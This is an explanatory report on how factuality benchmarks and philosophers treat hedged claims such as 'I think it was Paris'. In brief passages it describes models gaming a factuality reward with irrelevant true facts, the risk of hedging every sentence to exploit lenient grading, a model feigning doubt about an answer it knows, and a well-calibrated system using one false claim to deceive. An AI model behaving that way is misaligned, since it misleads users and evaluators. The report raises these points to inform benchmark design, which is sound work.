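# Scoring hedged and uncertainty-qualified claims in factuality evaluation

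## Hedges, errors and abstentions: the basic terms

A factuality evaluation tests whether what a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) writes is true. Researchers ask the model questions, compare its responses with reference answers or outside evidence, and turn the comparison into a score. Researchers usually call the model's false statements "hallucinations", but they disagree about which false statements the term covers. Much of the disagreement is about claims with a qualification, such as "I think", "possibly" or "about 60% sure".

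Suppose the question is which city hosted the 1960 Summer Olympics. The answer is Rome. A model might respond in any of these ways:

- "Rome."
- "Paris."
- "I think it was Paris."
- "I don't know."

When the correct answer is Rome, "Rome" is a correct plain claim and "Paris" is a wrong one. A plain claim is an answer given without qualification. "I don't know" is an abstention, a response that gives no answer. "I think it was Paris" is harder to classify because it gives a wrong answer but marks it as uncertain. It is a hedged claim, which is a specific answer accompanied by a hedge. A hedge is any wording that lowers the speaker's commitment to a claim, such as "I think" here.

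An evaluator can count a hedged wrong answer as wrong, since it still leaves the person who asked with a wrong answer in mind. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), which presents a benchmark of short factual questions, treats any answer that contradicts the reference as incorrect, even if it is hedged.

Or an evaluator can count it as no answer at all. The grading prompt in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists "I am not sure" and other expressions of high uncertainty as abstention, so a sufficiently doubtful "Paris" could land in the same bin as "I don't know". The annotators of *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, label a cautious answer "no hallucination", which also lets the error off. (Their guidelines do treat "many people believe" as a hallucination, so apparently the caution has to be the model's own.)

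*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) defines hallucination so that a vague or non-committal wrong answer is incorrect but not a hallucination. A wrong answer such as "I think it was Paris" might still count as a hallucination, because the definition makes an exception for specific false details and a city is a specific detail. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make a more general case for leniency in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. They want to reserve "hallucination" for confident errors, and they treat an error with an appropriate hedge as a hypothesis that the user can check.

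What an evaluator decides here also affects the scoring of a fifth response, "I think it was Rome". If a hedge reduces the penalty for a wrong answer, the evaluator might also ask whether it should reduce the credit for a correct one.

### How an evaluation checks an answer

Short answers are simple to grade. SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, each written to have a single indisputable answer, and OpenAI kept only those on which two people, working independently, agreed. A person can grade the responses, but the grader is usually another language model. In SimpleQA, a version of ChatGPT compares each response with the reference answer and labels it "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", which is the benchmark's term for an abstention.

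This works because one response contains roughly one claim. A biography contains dozens. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in the biographies ChatGPT wrote at the time, and 40% of the sentences contained both supported and unsupported information. A single verdict on the whole text, or even on each sentence, leaves out most of this detail.

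Evaluators split the text into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one checkable piece of information. For example, "Rome hosted the 1960 Summer Olympics, which opened in August" becomes "Rome hosted the 1960 Summer Olympics" and "The 1960 Summer Olympics opened in August." A grader checks each claim against a chosen source. The share of claims that the source supports is the answer's factual precision. In one evaluation that used Wikipedia as the source, ChatGPT scored 58% and PerplexityAI, which had a search engine, scored 72%.

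Precision alone is easy to satisfy, because a biography consisting of one correct sentence gets full marks. Min and colleagues acknowledged this and said that they left abstentions out of the average. ChatGPT declined 14% of the requests, which presumably helped its score.

What is missing is factual recall, how much of the expected correct information an answer supplies. Nobody has a complete list of the facts that a good answer ought to contain, so recall needs a stand-in. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, use a number K, the median number of claims that models make when answering prompts of the same type. Their method runs in three stages (extract the claims, search Google for evidence, verify each claim against the results) and ends in this arithmetic, with S for the number of supported claims:

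- precision P = S / (number of claims made)
- recall R = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K
- combined score F1 = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if no claim has support

Suppose K, the number of supported claims needed for full recall, is 20. An answer with 5 claims, all supported, has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and a combined score of 0.4. An answer with 25 claims, 18 of them supported, has a precision of 0.72, a recall of 0.9 and a combined score of 0.8. The longer answer scores twice as high even though seven of its claims are unsupported.

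Abstaining can lower a score like this considerably. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, used VeriScore to compare methods on five benchmarks of long answers. One method, which gets models to abstain when they are likely to be wrong, lowered the average score of a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 60.6 to 37.9.

VeriScore counts a claim as "unsupported" whether the search results contradict it or are inconclusive. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, the evidence supported 55%, contradicted under 3%, and was inconclusive for the remaining 42% or so. A low precision can therefore mean that a model writes falsehoods or that it writes things Google's first ten results don't settle, which makes the combined category awkward for anyone studying hedged *false* claims.

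### Kinds of hedge

Models have many ways to hedge, and the differences matter to a grader.

| Kind | Example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Belief phrase | "I think it was Paris" | Keeps the answer, lowers the commitment |
| Possibility word | "It was possibly Paris" | Keeps the answer, presents it as one that may be wrong |
| Numerical confidence | "Paris, 70% sure" | Keeps the answer, puts a figure on the commitment |
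| Several candidates | "Either Paris or Rome" | Widens the answer to a short list |
| Approximation | "Around 100,000 people" | Widens the answer to a range |
| General disclaimer | "I may have made mistakes, so please check" | Covers the whole response, singles out no claim |

The distinction in this table is an old one in linguistics, and *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) adopts it. *Approximators* such as "about" or "somewhat" change the content of a statement, while *plausibility shields* such as "I think" reduce the speaker's commitment to it without changing the content. (Some linguists don't count shields as hedges at all.) If a crowd numbered 98,000, "around 100,000" is true, and a grader who marks it down has made a mistake. "I think it was exactly 100,000" is a wrong answer expressed with doubt, like "I think it was Paris".

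Possibility words are the easiest hedges to find by machine. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) has a typical list: might, could, may, perhaps, possibly, maybe, probably, likely, forms of "seem" and "appear", unclear, uncertain. A program searches for these as whole words (or word beginnings, for "seem" and "appear") and skips any that closely follow "not" or "never". This takes little compute and is fairly reliable for the words listed, but the list omits "I think", and word matching can't recognise "either Paris or Rome" or "70% sure". Counting matches also treats "probably" and "possibly" alike, though most readers would take them to mean quite different things.

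Numbers avoid that last problem but sound less natural. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the example "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They also point out that a speaker can signal doubt by leaving out detail, answering "sometime in autumn" where a bluffer would say "September 30". This is similar to an approximation, in that the claim is weaker and more likely to be true but doesn't sound hesitant.

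The border between hedging and abstaining is blurred too. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, describes abstention as a spectrum that includes merely expressing uncertainty. It counts a model that declines to answer and then suggests what the answer might be as a case of "partial abstention". This report distinguishes hedging from abstaining by whether the response gives a specific answer. "I can't say for certain, but it might be Paris" is therefore a hedged claim, even though it begins like an abstention.

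A general disclaimer such as "please check" applies equally to every sentence in a response, so it doesn't help the reader choose which ones to check.

### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

A hedge is useful only if it tracks something, which in the simplest case is the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to the claim being true. Researchers can ask the model for this probability directly. They can also ask the same question many times and measure how often the same answer comes back, as OpenAI did with 100 repetitions per question. The idea is that a model that answers "Paris" 95 times is more confident in that answer than one whose answers are split among five cities.

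Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 75% of the claims to which it attaches 75% confidence are true. OpenAI's 2024 models fell well short of this when asked to state their confidence as a percentage, and consistently overstated it.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates true claims from false ones. A model can be perfectly calibrated and still have no discrimination. Yona and colleagues give the standard example, in which a model attaches "60% sure" to every answer and 60% of its answers are right. Its stated confidence matches its accuracy, but because the figure is the same for every answer, readers can't use it to tell right answers from wrong ones.

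A second model might also get 60 out of 100 answers right, but label 50 of the 100 "90% sure" and the other 50 "30% sure". If 45 of the first group and 15 of the second are right, this model is also perfectly calibrated. Unlike the first model's hedges, its hedges are useful, because a user who double-checks only the "30% sure" answers will catch 35 of the 40 errors.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The uniform "60% sure" model scores 0.5, the same as chance. The two-level model scores about 0.81, which is realistic, since real confidence signals on factual questions mostly scored between 0.70 and 0.85 in the studies Yona and colleagues collected.

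This range is the main reason to care about hedged claims. If confidence separated true from false almost perfectly, a model could state what it knew, abstain on the rest, and have little need to hedge. At an AUROC of 0.81, the two-level model has to give up 15 right answers to suppress those 35 errors. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. To reduce errors to 5% by abstaining, it had to discard 52% of its correct answers. Hedging lets a model give those answers and mark them as uncertain.

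Hedges in current models may say little about how confident the model is. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models and found that the average confidence behind one hedge phrase was often close to the average behind another, so the wording varied considerably more than the confidence did.

### Why the scoring matters

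How models rank depends on what the score counts. On the current leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark of factual knowledge, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and does neither for refusals. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest "hallucination rate", at 4%, and the tiny LFM3-1.7B has the third lowest.

That rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all answers that were not fully correct, so it depends heavily on how the grader treats hedges. A model with 70 right answers, 20 wrong answers and 10 abstentions has a rate of 20 out of 30, or 67%. If half of the wrong answers included an "I think" and the grader moved those to "not attempted", the rate would drop to 33% without any change in the model's answers.

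Scores also shape models, because developers train and select models to do well on them. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used strictly binary grading, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Under this grading, "I don't know" scores 0 and a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that abstains when uncertain.

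The effect is most direct when a factuality score is itself the training reward. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that a model trained for factual precision alone learned to write much shorter, less detailed answers. Models could still exploit a reward that also counted detail. Asked who Leon Wildes was, one model identified him as an immigration attorney and then filled its answer with correct facts about immigration law. Precision rose without these side effects only when the reward combined precision, detail and relevance. If a reward forgave every hedged error, a model could exploit it even more easily by putting "I think" in front of every sentence.

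## Is "I think it was Paris" false if it was Rome?

Two evaluators can agree on every fact about the 1960 Olympics and still grade "I think it was Paris" differently, because they disagree about what the model claimed. Philosophers of language have worked on sentences like this since at least the 1950s, with human speakers in mind. There are three main ways to read one:

- The claim reading: the model claims that Paris hosted the Games, but with less commitment than usual. The claim is false, because Rome hosted them.
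- The possibility reading: the model claims only that Paris may have been the host, as far as some body of evidence goes. This can be true even though the host was Rome.
- The belief reading: the model reports its own opinion. The report is true if the model does favour Paris.

With "I think", the choice is mostly between the claim reading and the belief reading. The possibility reading matters more for "possibly" and "might".

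### What "I think" adds

The claim reading treats "I think" as a plausibility shield, which does not change the content of the statement. According to *Hedged Assertion* (Benton and van Elswyk, 2020), a speaker who says "Jane left the party, I think" takes less responsibility than one who says "Jane left the party".

The idea goes back to Urmson's *Parenthetical verbs* (1952). A parenthetical verb can come before a clause, as in "I suppose your house is very old", or after it, as in "Your house is very old, I suppose". Urmson held that in both positions the verb helps the listener judge how reliable the statement is, but is not part of the statement and does not describe the speaker's state of mind. If that is right, "I think it was Paris" is false whenever "It was Paris" is false.

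People's responses to hedged claims support this. Kauppinen, in *The Pragmatics of Transparent Belief Reports*, imagines Alison saying "I believe the keys are in the car". Barack, who was holding the keys when the two of them came in, answers that they can't be there. He is disagreeing about the keys, and Alison can reply "I guess I was wrong, then", although she was never wrong about what she believed.

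Kauppinen still thinks that the literal meaning is a belief report. If Alison truly says "I believe the keys are in the car" on Monday, then "Alison believed the keys were in the car" is true on Tuesday, which is hard to explain if "I believe" describes nothing. On Kauppinen's account, Barack infers the rest. They are looking for the keys, so Alison's state of mind would be irrelevant unless it indicated where the keys were. Since she could have said "The keys are in the car", her mention of a belief suggests that she isn't certain. Philosophers call a message that a speaker conveys this way, without literally saying it, an implicature.

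A grader would reach nearly the same result under either account. Someone who asks which city hosted the Games wants to know about the Games, not the model's beliefs, so on both accounts the model has conveyed "Paris". Kauppinen considers the defence "I only said I believed it" disingenuous, and compares it to sending a driver to a service station that closed years ago and then pointing out that nobody had said it was open.

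The question changes how a hedged sentence should be read. Benton and van Elswyk consider "Jane probably left the party" as an answer to two questions. If the question is "Who left the party?", the sentence is a hedged claim about Jane, and the right way to deny it is to say that only Jack left. If the question is "Who probably left the party?", it is a plain claim about a probability. In *Hedged testimony*, van Elswyk finds the same shift when a question contains "do you think". So marking "I think it was Paris" wrong is harder to justify when the benchmark question is "Which city do you think hosted the 1960 Olympics?" than when it is "Which city hosted the 1960 Olympics?".

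### "Might" and "possibly"

On the standard view, "It might have been Paris" is true if some body of information doesn't rule out Paris. It is hard to settle whose information counts, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* surveys the candidates.

The simplest option is to judge a "might" claim by the speaker's own information. If a model's information doesn't identify the host city, its claim "It might have been Paris" would then be true. But suppose Katie says that Laura might be in the living room, and Julia, who knows that Laura flew to Hungary that morning, tells her that can't be right. Katie will probably say that she was wrong, but she would have no reason to if only her own information counted.

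Perhaps the information of listeners or of some wider community counts too. Ian Hacking gives the example of a salvage crew whose mate makes mistakes working from an old ship's log and says that a wreck may be in a certain bay. Nobody knows otherwise, but a more careful look at the log would have put the wreck at least thirty miles further south. Hacking judges that the mate said something false, so information within easy reach seems to count as well. There must be limits to this, since a student in an exam can truly say that the answer might be "Gettier" even though the textbook at home rules it out.

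A model that answers from memory is in roughly the student's position. A model with a search engine is closer to the mate's, and a grader could reasonably be stricter with it.

Relativists such as Egan, Hawthorne and Weatherson hold that the truth of a "might" claim depends on the context in which someone evaluates it. On this view, a grader with the reference answer knows that the host was Rome, so every "It might have been Paris" is false from the grader's position. If instead only the speaker's information counts, nearly every such claim from a genuinely uncertain model is true.

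Some philosophers avoid the problem by treating "might" like Urmson's "I suppose", as a sign of doubt that adds nothing to the content of the claim. The main objection is Anna Papafragou's example of someone who can't remember her grandmother's itinerary and says "My grandmother might be in Venezuela" when the grandmother is in Brazil. The remark seems true, but it would be false if it had the same content as "My grandmother is in Venezuela". Defenders answer that people mistake the remark's sincerity for truth.

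### The case for counting an error

The argument is short:

1. Someone who asks which city hosted the Games wants the name of a city, and "I think it was Paris" supplies one.
2. An answer is right or wrong according to the city it supplies.
3. Paris is the wrong city, so the answer is wrong.

There is also the practical argument that hedges are cheap, so a rule that forgave hedged errors would be easy to exploit.

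The objection is that a speaker who says "I think it was Paris", and does think so, has behaved properly. Benton and van Elswyk say that a speaker does no wrong if her relation to a claim is the one she reports. A grader who gives "I think it was Paris" and "It was definitely Paris" the same mark treats honest doubt and bluffing alike.

One can reply that the grader is marking the answer, not the speaker's conduct. A pupil who writes a wrong date followed by a question mark has still got the date wrong, and the teacher can comment on the question mark separately. An evaluator can likewise report accuracy in one score and the quality of the model's confidence in another. The reply works as long as people look at both scores, because training a model on accuracy alone doesn't reward it for hedging honestly.

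### The case for counting an abstention

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark built around common misconceptions, counts an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting a false statement, and it allows expressions of uncertainty. Whether a false but hedged claim counts as truthful therefore depends on whether it is an assertion.

Many philosophers hold that people should assert only what they know. Benton and van Elswyk's evidence is partly about which combinations sound wrong. "Jane left the party but I don't know that she did" sounds close to a contradiction, while "Jane, I believe, left the party, but I don't know that she did" is fine. Apparently a plain statement presents the speaker as knowing, and the hedge takes this back. The argument for abstention then goes:

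1. Only a false assertion is an error.
2. To assert something is to present oneself as knowing it.
3. A speaker who says "I think it was Paris" doesn't present herself as knowing it.
4. So she has asserted nothing about who hosted the Games, and the response belongs with "I don't know".

Philosophers dispute premise 2. Some think belief or reasonable grounds are enough for assertion, and some count hedged claims as a weaker kind of assertion. But the bigger gap is in step 4. Even if "I think it was Paris" is a guess or conjecture rather than an assertion, it still, unlike "I don't know", gives a candidate city to the person who asked.

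Van Elswyk makes a related objection to Elin McCready's theory that a hedged statement doesn't affect the speaker's reputation, whether it is true or false. A score of zero works the same way. Van Elswyk argues that if hedges did only this, listeners would gain nothing from them and would have reason to suspect deception. Van Elswyk proposes instead that hedges exist to warn listeners of risk, and a warning makes sense only if the speaker is still offering them something to believe.

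A defender can say that "not attempted" is just a label for answers the speaker doesn't vouch for, whatever they communicate. This is consistent, but the label must then cover right answers too, so "I think it was Rome" must also score zero. The argument can't justify a benchmark that marks hedged wrong answers "not attempted" and hedged right answers "correct".

### The case for counting a partial error

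This argument starts from the idea that a false statement is worse the more firmly the speaker vouched for it. How firmly speakers vouch for a claim depends on whether they present themselves as knowing it, believing it or guessing it. Someone who says "I think it was Paris" vouches for Paris less firmly than someone who says "It was Paris" and more firmly than someone who says "I don't know", so the penalty for the hedged answer should fall between the penalties for the other two.

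Benton and van Elswyk call the connection between the position a speaker claims and the responsibility she takes on the "responsibility–position link". They also point out that philosophers usually treat responsibility as all or nothing, which suggests a good objection. On one version of the link, a speaker who hedges is fully responsible for something easier, having the sort of grounds a believer ought to have, rather than partly responsible for the claim. She meets that responsibility completely if she has decent grounds for "Paris" and fails completely if she made it up, so she is never half wrong.

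The evaluator can answer this without considering responsibility. Confidence comes in degrees even if responsibility doesn't, and a listener left 60% confident in Paris is less badly misinformed than one left 95% confident. The penalty then depends on how much confidence a phrase conveys to readers, which has to be measured experimentally.

### How *Truthful AI* handles uncertain statements

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) gives the most detailed treatment of the question for AI systems. It proposes standards against "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. The acceptable likelihood depends partly on how confident the system sounds. An unsure system can decline to answer or note its uncertainty, and according to the paper, noting uncertainty makes any falsehood "much less severe".

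Evans and colleagues also note that if a system writes "I think the sun is bright today", users may adopt the claim reading and take this as a statement about the sun, while evaluators adopt the belief reading and grade it as a statement about the system. They hope users would learn how evaluators treat such statements. If users don't, evaluators could treat the sentence as a direct claim about the sun, unless the system had clearly disavowed that interpretation.

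For ambiguous statements, they suggest scoring the accuracy of each interpretation from 0 to 1 and weighting it by how likely a listener is to take the statement that way. Suppose 80% of listeners would take "I think it was Paris" as a claim about the Olympics (false) and 20% as a claim about what the model believes (true, since it does favour Paris). The accuracy is then 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. A plain "It was Paris" scores 0, so the hedge helps only a little on these numbers.

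Averaging such scores could let many half-truths outweigh a clear lie. One suggested remedy is to measure how bad a statement is by (1 − accuracy)^*a*, where a larger *a* puts more weight on severe falsehoods. If *a* = 1, two statements of accuracy 0.5 are as bad as one outright falsehood, while if *a* = 3, it takes eight such statements.

Evans and colleagues are very permissive about statements that express enough doubt. They would let a system write that the Earth seems flat to it, provided it added that most people, including almost every scientist, disagree. They reason that evaluators may be wrong, and that a rule silencing dissent would make such mistakes harder to correct.

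They see a risk that systems will add caveats to everything, much as companies publish long terms of service that almost nobody reads. They expect users to find this irritating and switch to other systems. That may well happen in the market, but a benchmark has no users to lose, so its scoring rule would have to discourage excessive caveats.

### Hard cases

"Possibly 2 + 2 = 5" is a problem for the view that a hedge always helps. Until someone proves or refutes a mathematical conjecture, we can sensibly say that it may be true and may be false, even though one of the two is mathematically impossible. But everyone knows what 2 + 2 is, so the evidence rules out 5 and the hedged statement is false even on the possibility reading. By the argument for abstention, it would still score zero, because the speaker hasn't claimed to know it. A partial penalty is better, but it seems odd to reduce the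 penalty for doubt that nobody could reasonably have.

The argument for counting an error applies to "I'm 90% sure it was Paris" but not to "There's a 10% chance it was Paris", which doesn't offer Paris as the answer. The second speaker thinks Paris is unlikely, so a grader who marks the response wrong for mentioning the wrong city has misread it. Under the argument for abstention, both answers score zero because neither speaker claims knowledge, although the first answer is far more misleading. A penalty that rises with the stated confidence avoids both problems.

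When a system says it is "90% sure", one in ten such claims should turn out false, so a single miss doesn't prove that the figure was wrong. Evans and colleagues would have evaluators compare the stated probability with the evidence, so even a confident figure could be too low as well as too high. They also warn against relying on good calibration overall. A system could attach 90% to nine clearly true statements and one clearly false one. It would be perfectly calibrated, but it would mislead listeners slightly about the nine and badly about the tenth, which it might have picked to deceive them.

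Suppose a nurse asks for a drug's maximum daily dose, which is 4 grams, and the model responds "I believe it's 8 grams". On the belief reading this may be true, but that reading is of little use here because the nurse needs a number to act on. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, note that hedged responses are often hard to use in downstream tasks, and a dose is a clear example because the nurse has to choose one. A fixed reduction in the penalty for "I believe" would apply equally to this error and to naming the wrong Olympic host. Evans and colleagues want the line between acceptable and unacceptable statements to vary by domain, which would allow a smaller reduction for medical questions, or none.

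Lastly, a model may hedge on a question it can answer reliably. Suppose a model answers "Rome" every time researchers ask it privately, but tells a user "I think it was Paris". That answer is false on both the belief reading and the claim reading. The hedge doesn't express real doubt, so honest uncertainty is no reason to score the answer leniently.

### Should a true claim lose credit for a needless hedge?

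The same model might tell the user "I think it was Rome". This is true on all three readings, because Rome was the host, the evidence leaves Rome open, and the model favours Rome. But it wrongly suggests that the model doesn't know. Benton and van Elswyk find the same fault in "Jane, I believe, left the party; indeed, I know that she did", where the claim to know makes the earlier hedge bizarre.

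Van Elswyk argues that speakers who hedge for strategic purposes deprive their listeners of the grounds for a firmer belief. As a result, a user might spend ten minutes checking an answer that needed no checking. Evans and colleagues add that caveats better show which statements are unusually uncertain when they are used only occasionally.

The case against taking off marks for a needless hedge is that the grader usually can't tell whether it was needless. A model that was unsure and guessed right would have written the same words. Penalising that model would punish honesty, and the grader could avoid this only by finding out how confident the model was.

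How a grader scores hedged wrong answers also limits how they can score hedged right ones. Suppose a hedge halves the penalty for a wrong answer but doesn't reduce the credit for a right one. Hedging then never lowers a score and sometimes raises it, so the best policy is to hedge every answer. A grader who gives partial credit for hedged wrong answers therefore has to take something off "I think it was Rome", whether or not the doubt was honest. A grader who counts every hedged falsehood as a full error can give "I think it was Rome" full marks, because hedging then doesn't change the score.

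## How short-answer benchmarks grade hedged answers

Benchmark designers have to specify how to grade hedged answers in their written instructions to graders. If the correct answer is Rome, most current instructions mark "I think it was Rome" correct and "I think it was Paris" wrong. They differ on less clear answers, such as "either Paris or Rome" or "I don't know, but it could have been Paris".

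### Truth scores and "No comment"

TruthfulQA, a 2021 benchmark of common misconceptions, has 817 questions. Lin and colleagues graded models' answers by hand, giving each answer one of 13 labels, each with a preset truth score between 0 and 1. Two of the labels are for hedged claims: a "qualified truth" scores 0.8 and a "qualified lie" scores 0.2, compared with 1 and 0 for the unhedged versions. Their example of a qualified lie answers a question about how much of the brain people use: "I'm not sure of the exact percentage, but I think it's around 10%."

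The benchmark's definition of truthfulness allows expressions of uncertainty but leaves open whether the 10% answer counts as true. These labels give that answer a score of 0.2, up from 0 without the hedge. It still counts as false in the headline results, where Lin and colleagues counted only scores of 0.5 or more as true.

"No comment" scores 1 for truthfulness, even if the model could have given the right answer. A model that always gave this response would get a perfect truthfulness score but be useless, so Lin and colleagues scored informativeness separately. A full answer gets 1 for informativeness, a hedged answer gets 0.7, and "I have no comment" gets 0.1 if the question has an answer.

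The results show why the second score was necessary. With its usual prompt, the largest version of GPT-3 was truthful on 20% of the questions, and both truthful and informative on 18%. Lin and colleagues then tried a prompt that told it to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. Truthfulness rose to 58%, the best result of any model in the main experiments, but the share of answers that were also informative rose only to 21%. Nearly all of the improvement came from answers that told the user nothing. (A human participant managed 94% and 87%.)

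Lin and colleagues also report an average of the two scores multiplied together, and here hedging does rather well:

| Answer | Truth | Informativeness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, plain and true | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Hedged and true | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Hedged and false | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| "I have no comment" | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Plain and false | 0.0 | any | 0.00 |

This measure scores a hedged falsehood slightly higher than silence, so abstaining on an answerable question would never improve a model's score. The headline measure requires an answer to be both true and informative, so a hedged falsehood, which isn't true, fails just as silence does for being uninformative.

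A year later, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) used TruthfulQA to test a DeepMind model that cites evidence for its answers. The paper replaced the 13 labels with two questions, whether the answer was truthful and whether it was informative, which paid raters could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". Raters had to count an answer as truthful if it "expresses uncertainty", but not if it paraphrases one of the incorrect answers shown on the screen. "I think it's around 10%" does both, so a rater could reasonably mark it either way, although both teams used the same definition.

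### SimpleQA's three labels

SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in October 2024, removes most of this ambiguity. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen et al., 2024), the paper that introduced it, includes the full grader prompt. An answer is "correct" if it fully contains the reference answer and doesn't contradict it. An answer that contradicts the reference answer is "incorrect", even if the contradiction is hedged. An answer that neither fully contains the reference answer nor contradicts it is "not attempted".

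Most of the prompt's examples are answers to the question of what Barack Obama's children are called (Malia and Sasha):

- "Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" is correct.
- "It may be the case that Obama's child is named James" is incorrect.
- An answer that gives Malia's name and admits to not being sure of the other is not attempted.

So hedging doesn't change whether an answer is graded as correct. This also applies to each part of an answer. Asked which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, a model might reply "Wout Weghorst and I think van Dijk scored". Weghorst is right, but the hedged addition of van Dijk makes the whole answer incorrect.

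Admitting ignorance does help when it replaces a false claim rather than accompanying one. The bare answer "Malia" is graded incorrect, presumably because it implies that she is the only child. The answer that names Malia and admits a gap in knowledge is not graded incorrect, because it contains no falsehood.

Approximate answers can also avoid being marked incorrect. If the reference answer is 120k, "100k" is graded incorrect, but "around 100k" is graded not attempted, on the grounds that it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference. "More than 50k" gets the same label, even though it is true. Treating "around" as part of the claim's content makes sense, but the label is still generous to "around 100k", since few people would describe 120,000 that way.

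To combine the labels into one score, Wei and colleagues take the harmonic mean of two percentages: the share of all questions that the model answered correctly, and the share of attempted questions that it answered correctly. With *c* correct answers, *i* incorrect ones and *n* not attempted, this F-score is

F = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*).

An incorrect answer adds 2 to the denominator, and an unattempted one adds 1. Relabeling a response from "incorrect" to "not attempted" therefore raises the score.

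### What to do with a list of guesses

The 2024 prompt is ambiguous about answers that offer several options. One of its examples of an incorrect answer suggests three possible pairs of names for Obama's children, including the right pair. But the prompt also permits "hedging and guessing" if the response fully includes the right answer and contains nothing wrong. If the right answer is Rome, a grader could read "either Paris or Rome" as a permissible hedge or as incorrect because it includes Paris.

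*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) rewrote this part of the prompt for a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. Under the new rule, a response may mention several candidates as long as it eventually commits to one, which the grader then judges. "Paris or Rome, but more likely Rome" is correct if the answer is Rome. The grader marks a response that never commits as "not attempted", and this category now includes the list of names for Obama's children. A hedged statement that commits to a wrong answer is still incorrect, as it was in 2024.

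Haas and colleagues wanted to make sure that a model gains nothing by listing possible answers until one is right. Their rule prevents graders from marking such a list correct, but it is more lenient than the 2024 example because it counts the list as not attempted rather than incorrect. Suppose a model gets 40 questions right and 40 wrong, and answers the other 20 with uncommitted lists. If the lists count as incorrect, F = 80 / (80 + 120), or 40%. If they count as not attempted, F = 80 / (80 + 80 + 20), or 44%.

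I still think the newer label is better, because "either Paris or Rome" is true and the older rule put it in the same category as "Paris".

The "Hedged" column in the results table of *SimpleQA Verified* gives the percentage of questions that a model did not attempt, not how often it expressed doubt about a specific answer. The figure is 64.5% for Claude Opus 4, 5.4% for GPT-5 and 1.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest F-score at the time (55.6%). A model that put "I think" in front of every answer would score 0%, since the grader would mark all of its answers correct or incorrect. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a broader set of factuality benchmarks, also uses "hedging rate" for the share of questions not attempted.

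Later researchers have adapted the SimpleQA prompt in ways that matter for hedges, so two scores "on SimpleQA" may not be comparable:

- *Cycle-Consistent Search* (2026), which is about training models to search, keeps the 2024 wording on hedged errors.
- *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) tells the grader to ignore "linguistic cues" and to count even random guesses as attempts. It also accepts any answer that "covers" the correct one, which could make "either Paris or Rome" correct.
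- *Cortex* (2026), which is about storing information in a model's parameters, cuts the prompt to a few lines and drops the rule about hedged errors. Its description of the "not attempted" label includes "uncertainty", so a grader might excuse "I'm not sure, but I think it was Paris".

### AA-Omniscience and the words "I don't know"

The F-score still rewards a guess that has at least a 50% chance of being right, and Wei and colleagues suggested deducting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer instead. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, did this in a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Their grader has four labels: correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. The score is

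100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*),

where *c* is the number of correct answers, *p* the number of partially correct ones, *i* the number of incorrect ones and *a* the number of abstentions. A right answer is thus worth one point and a wrong answer costs one. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model that always abstains gets 0.

The "partially correct" grade depends on an answer's level of detail, not on whether it is hedged. If the reference answer is 24.8, "25" is partially correct. Such an answer earns no points, because *p* appears only in the formula's denominator.

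Subtracting wrong answers from right ones can reverse a ranking based on F-score. In SimpleQA's original results, GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and 60.8% wrong, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong and did not attempt the rest. GPT-4o had the higher F-score, 38.4% against 35.0%, but Claude ranks higher when wrong answers are subtracted, with −7.2 against −22.6.

The grading prompt has no rule for hedged answers such as "I think it was Paris". It defines an incorrect answer as one that contradicts the reference or differs from it in meaning, and reserves "not attempted" for models that refuse, leave the answer out, ask for more context or explicitly say that they don't know. "I think it was Paris" doesn't qualify as "not attempted", so it is presumably incorrect. Such answers may be rare, since the instructions tell models to give "JUST the answer" and to say clearly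 if they don't know.

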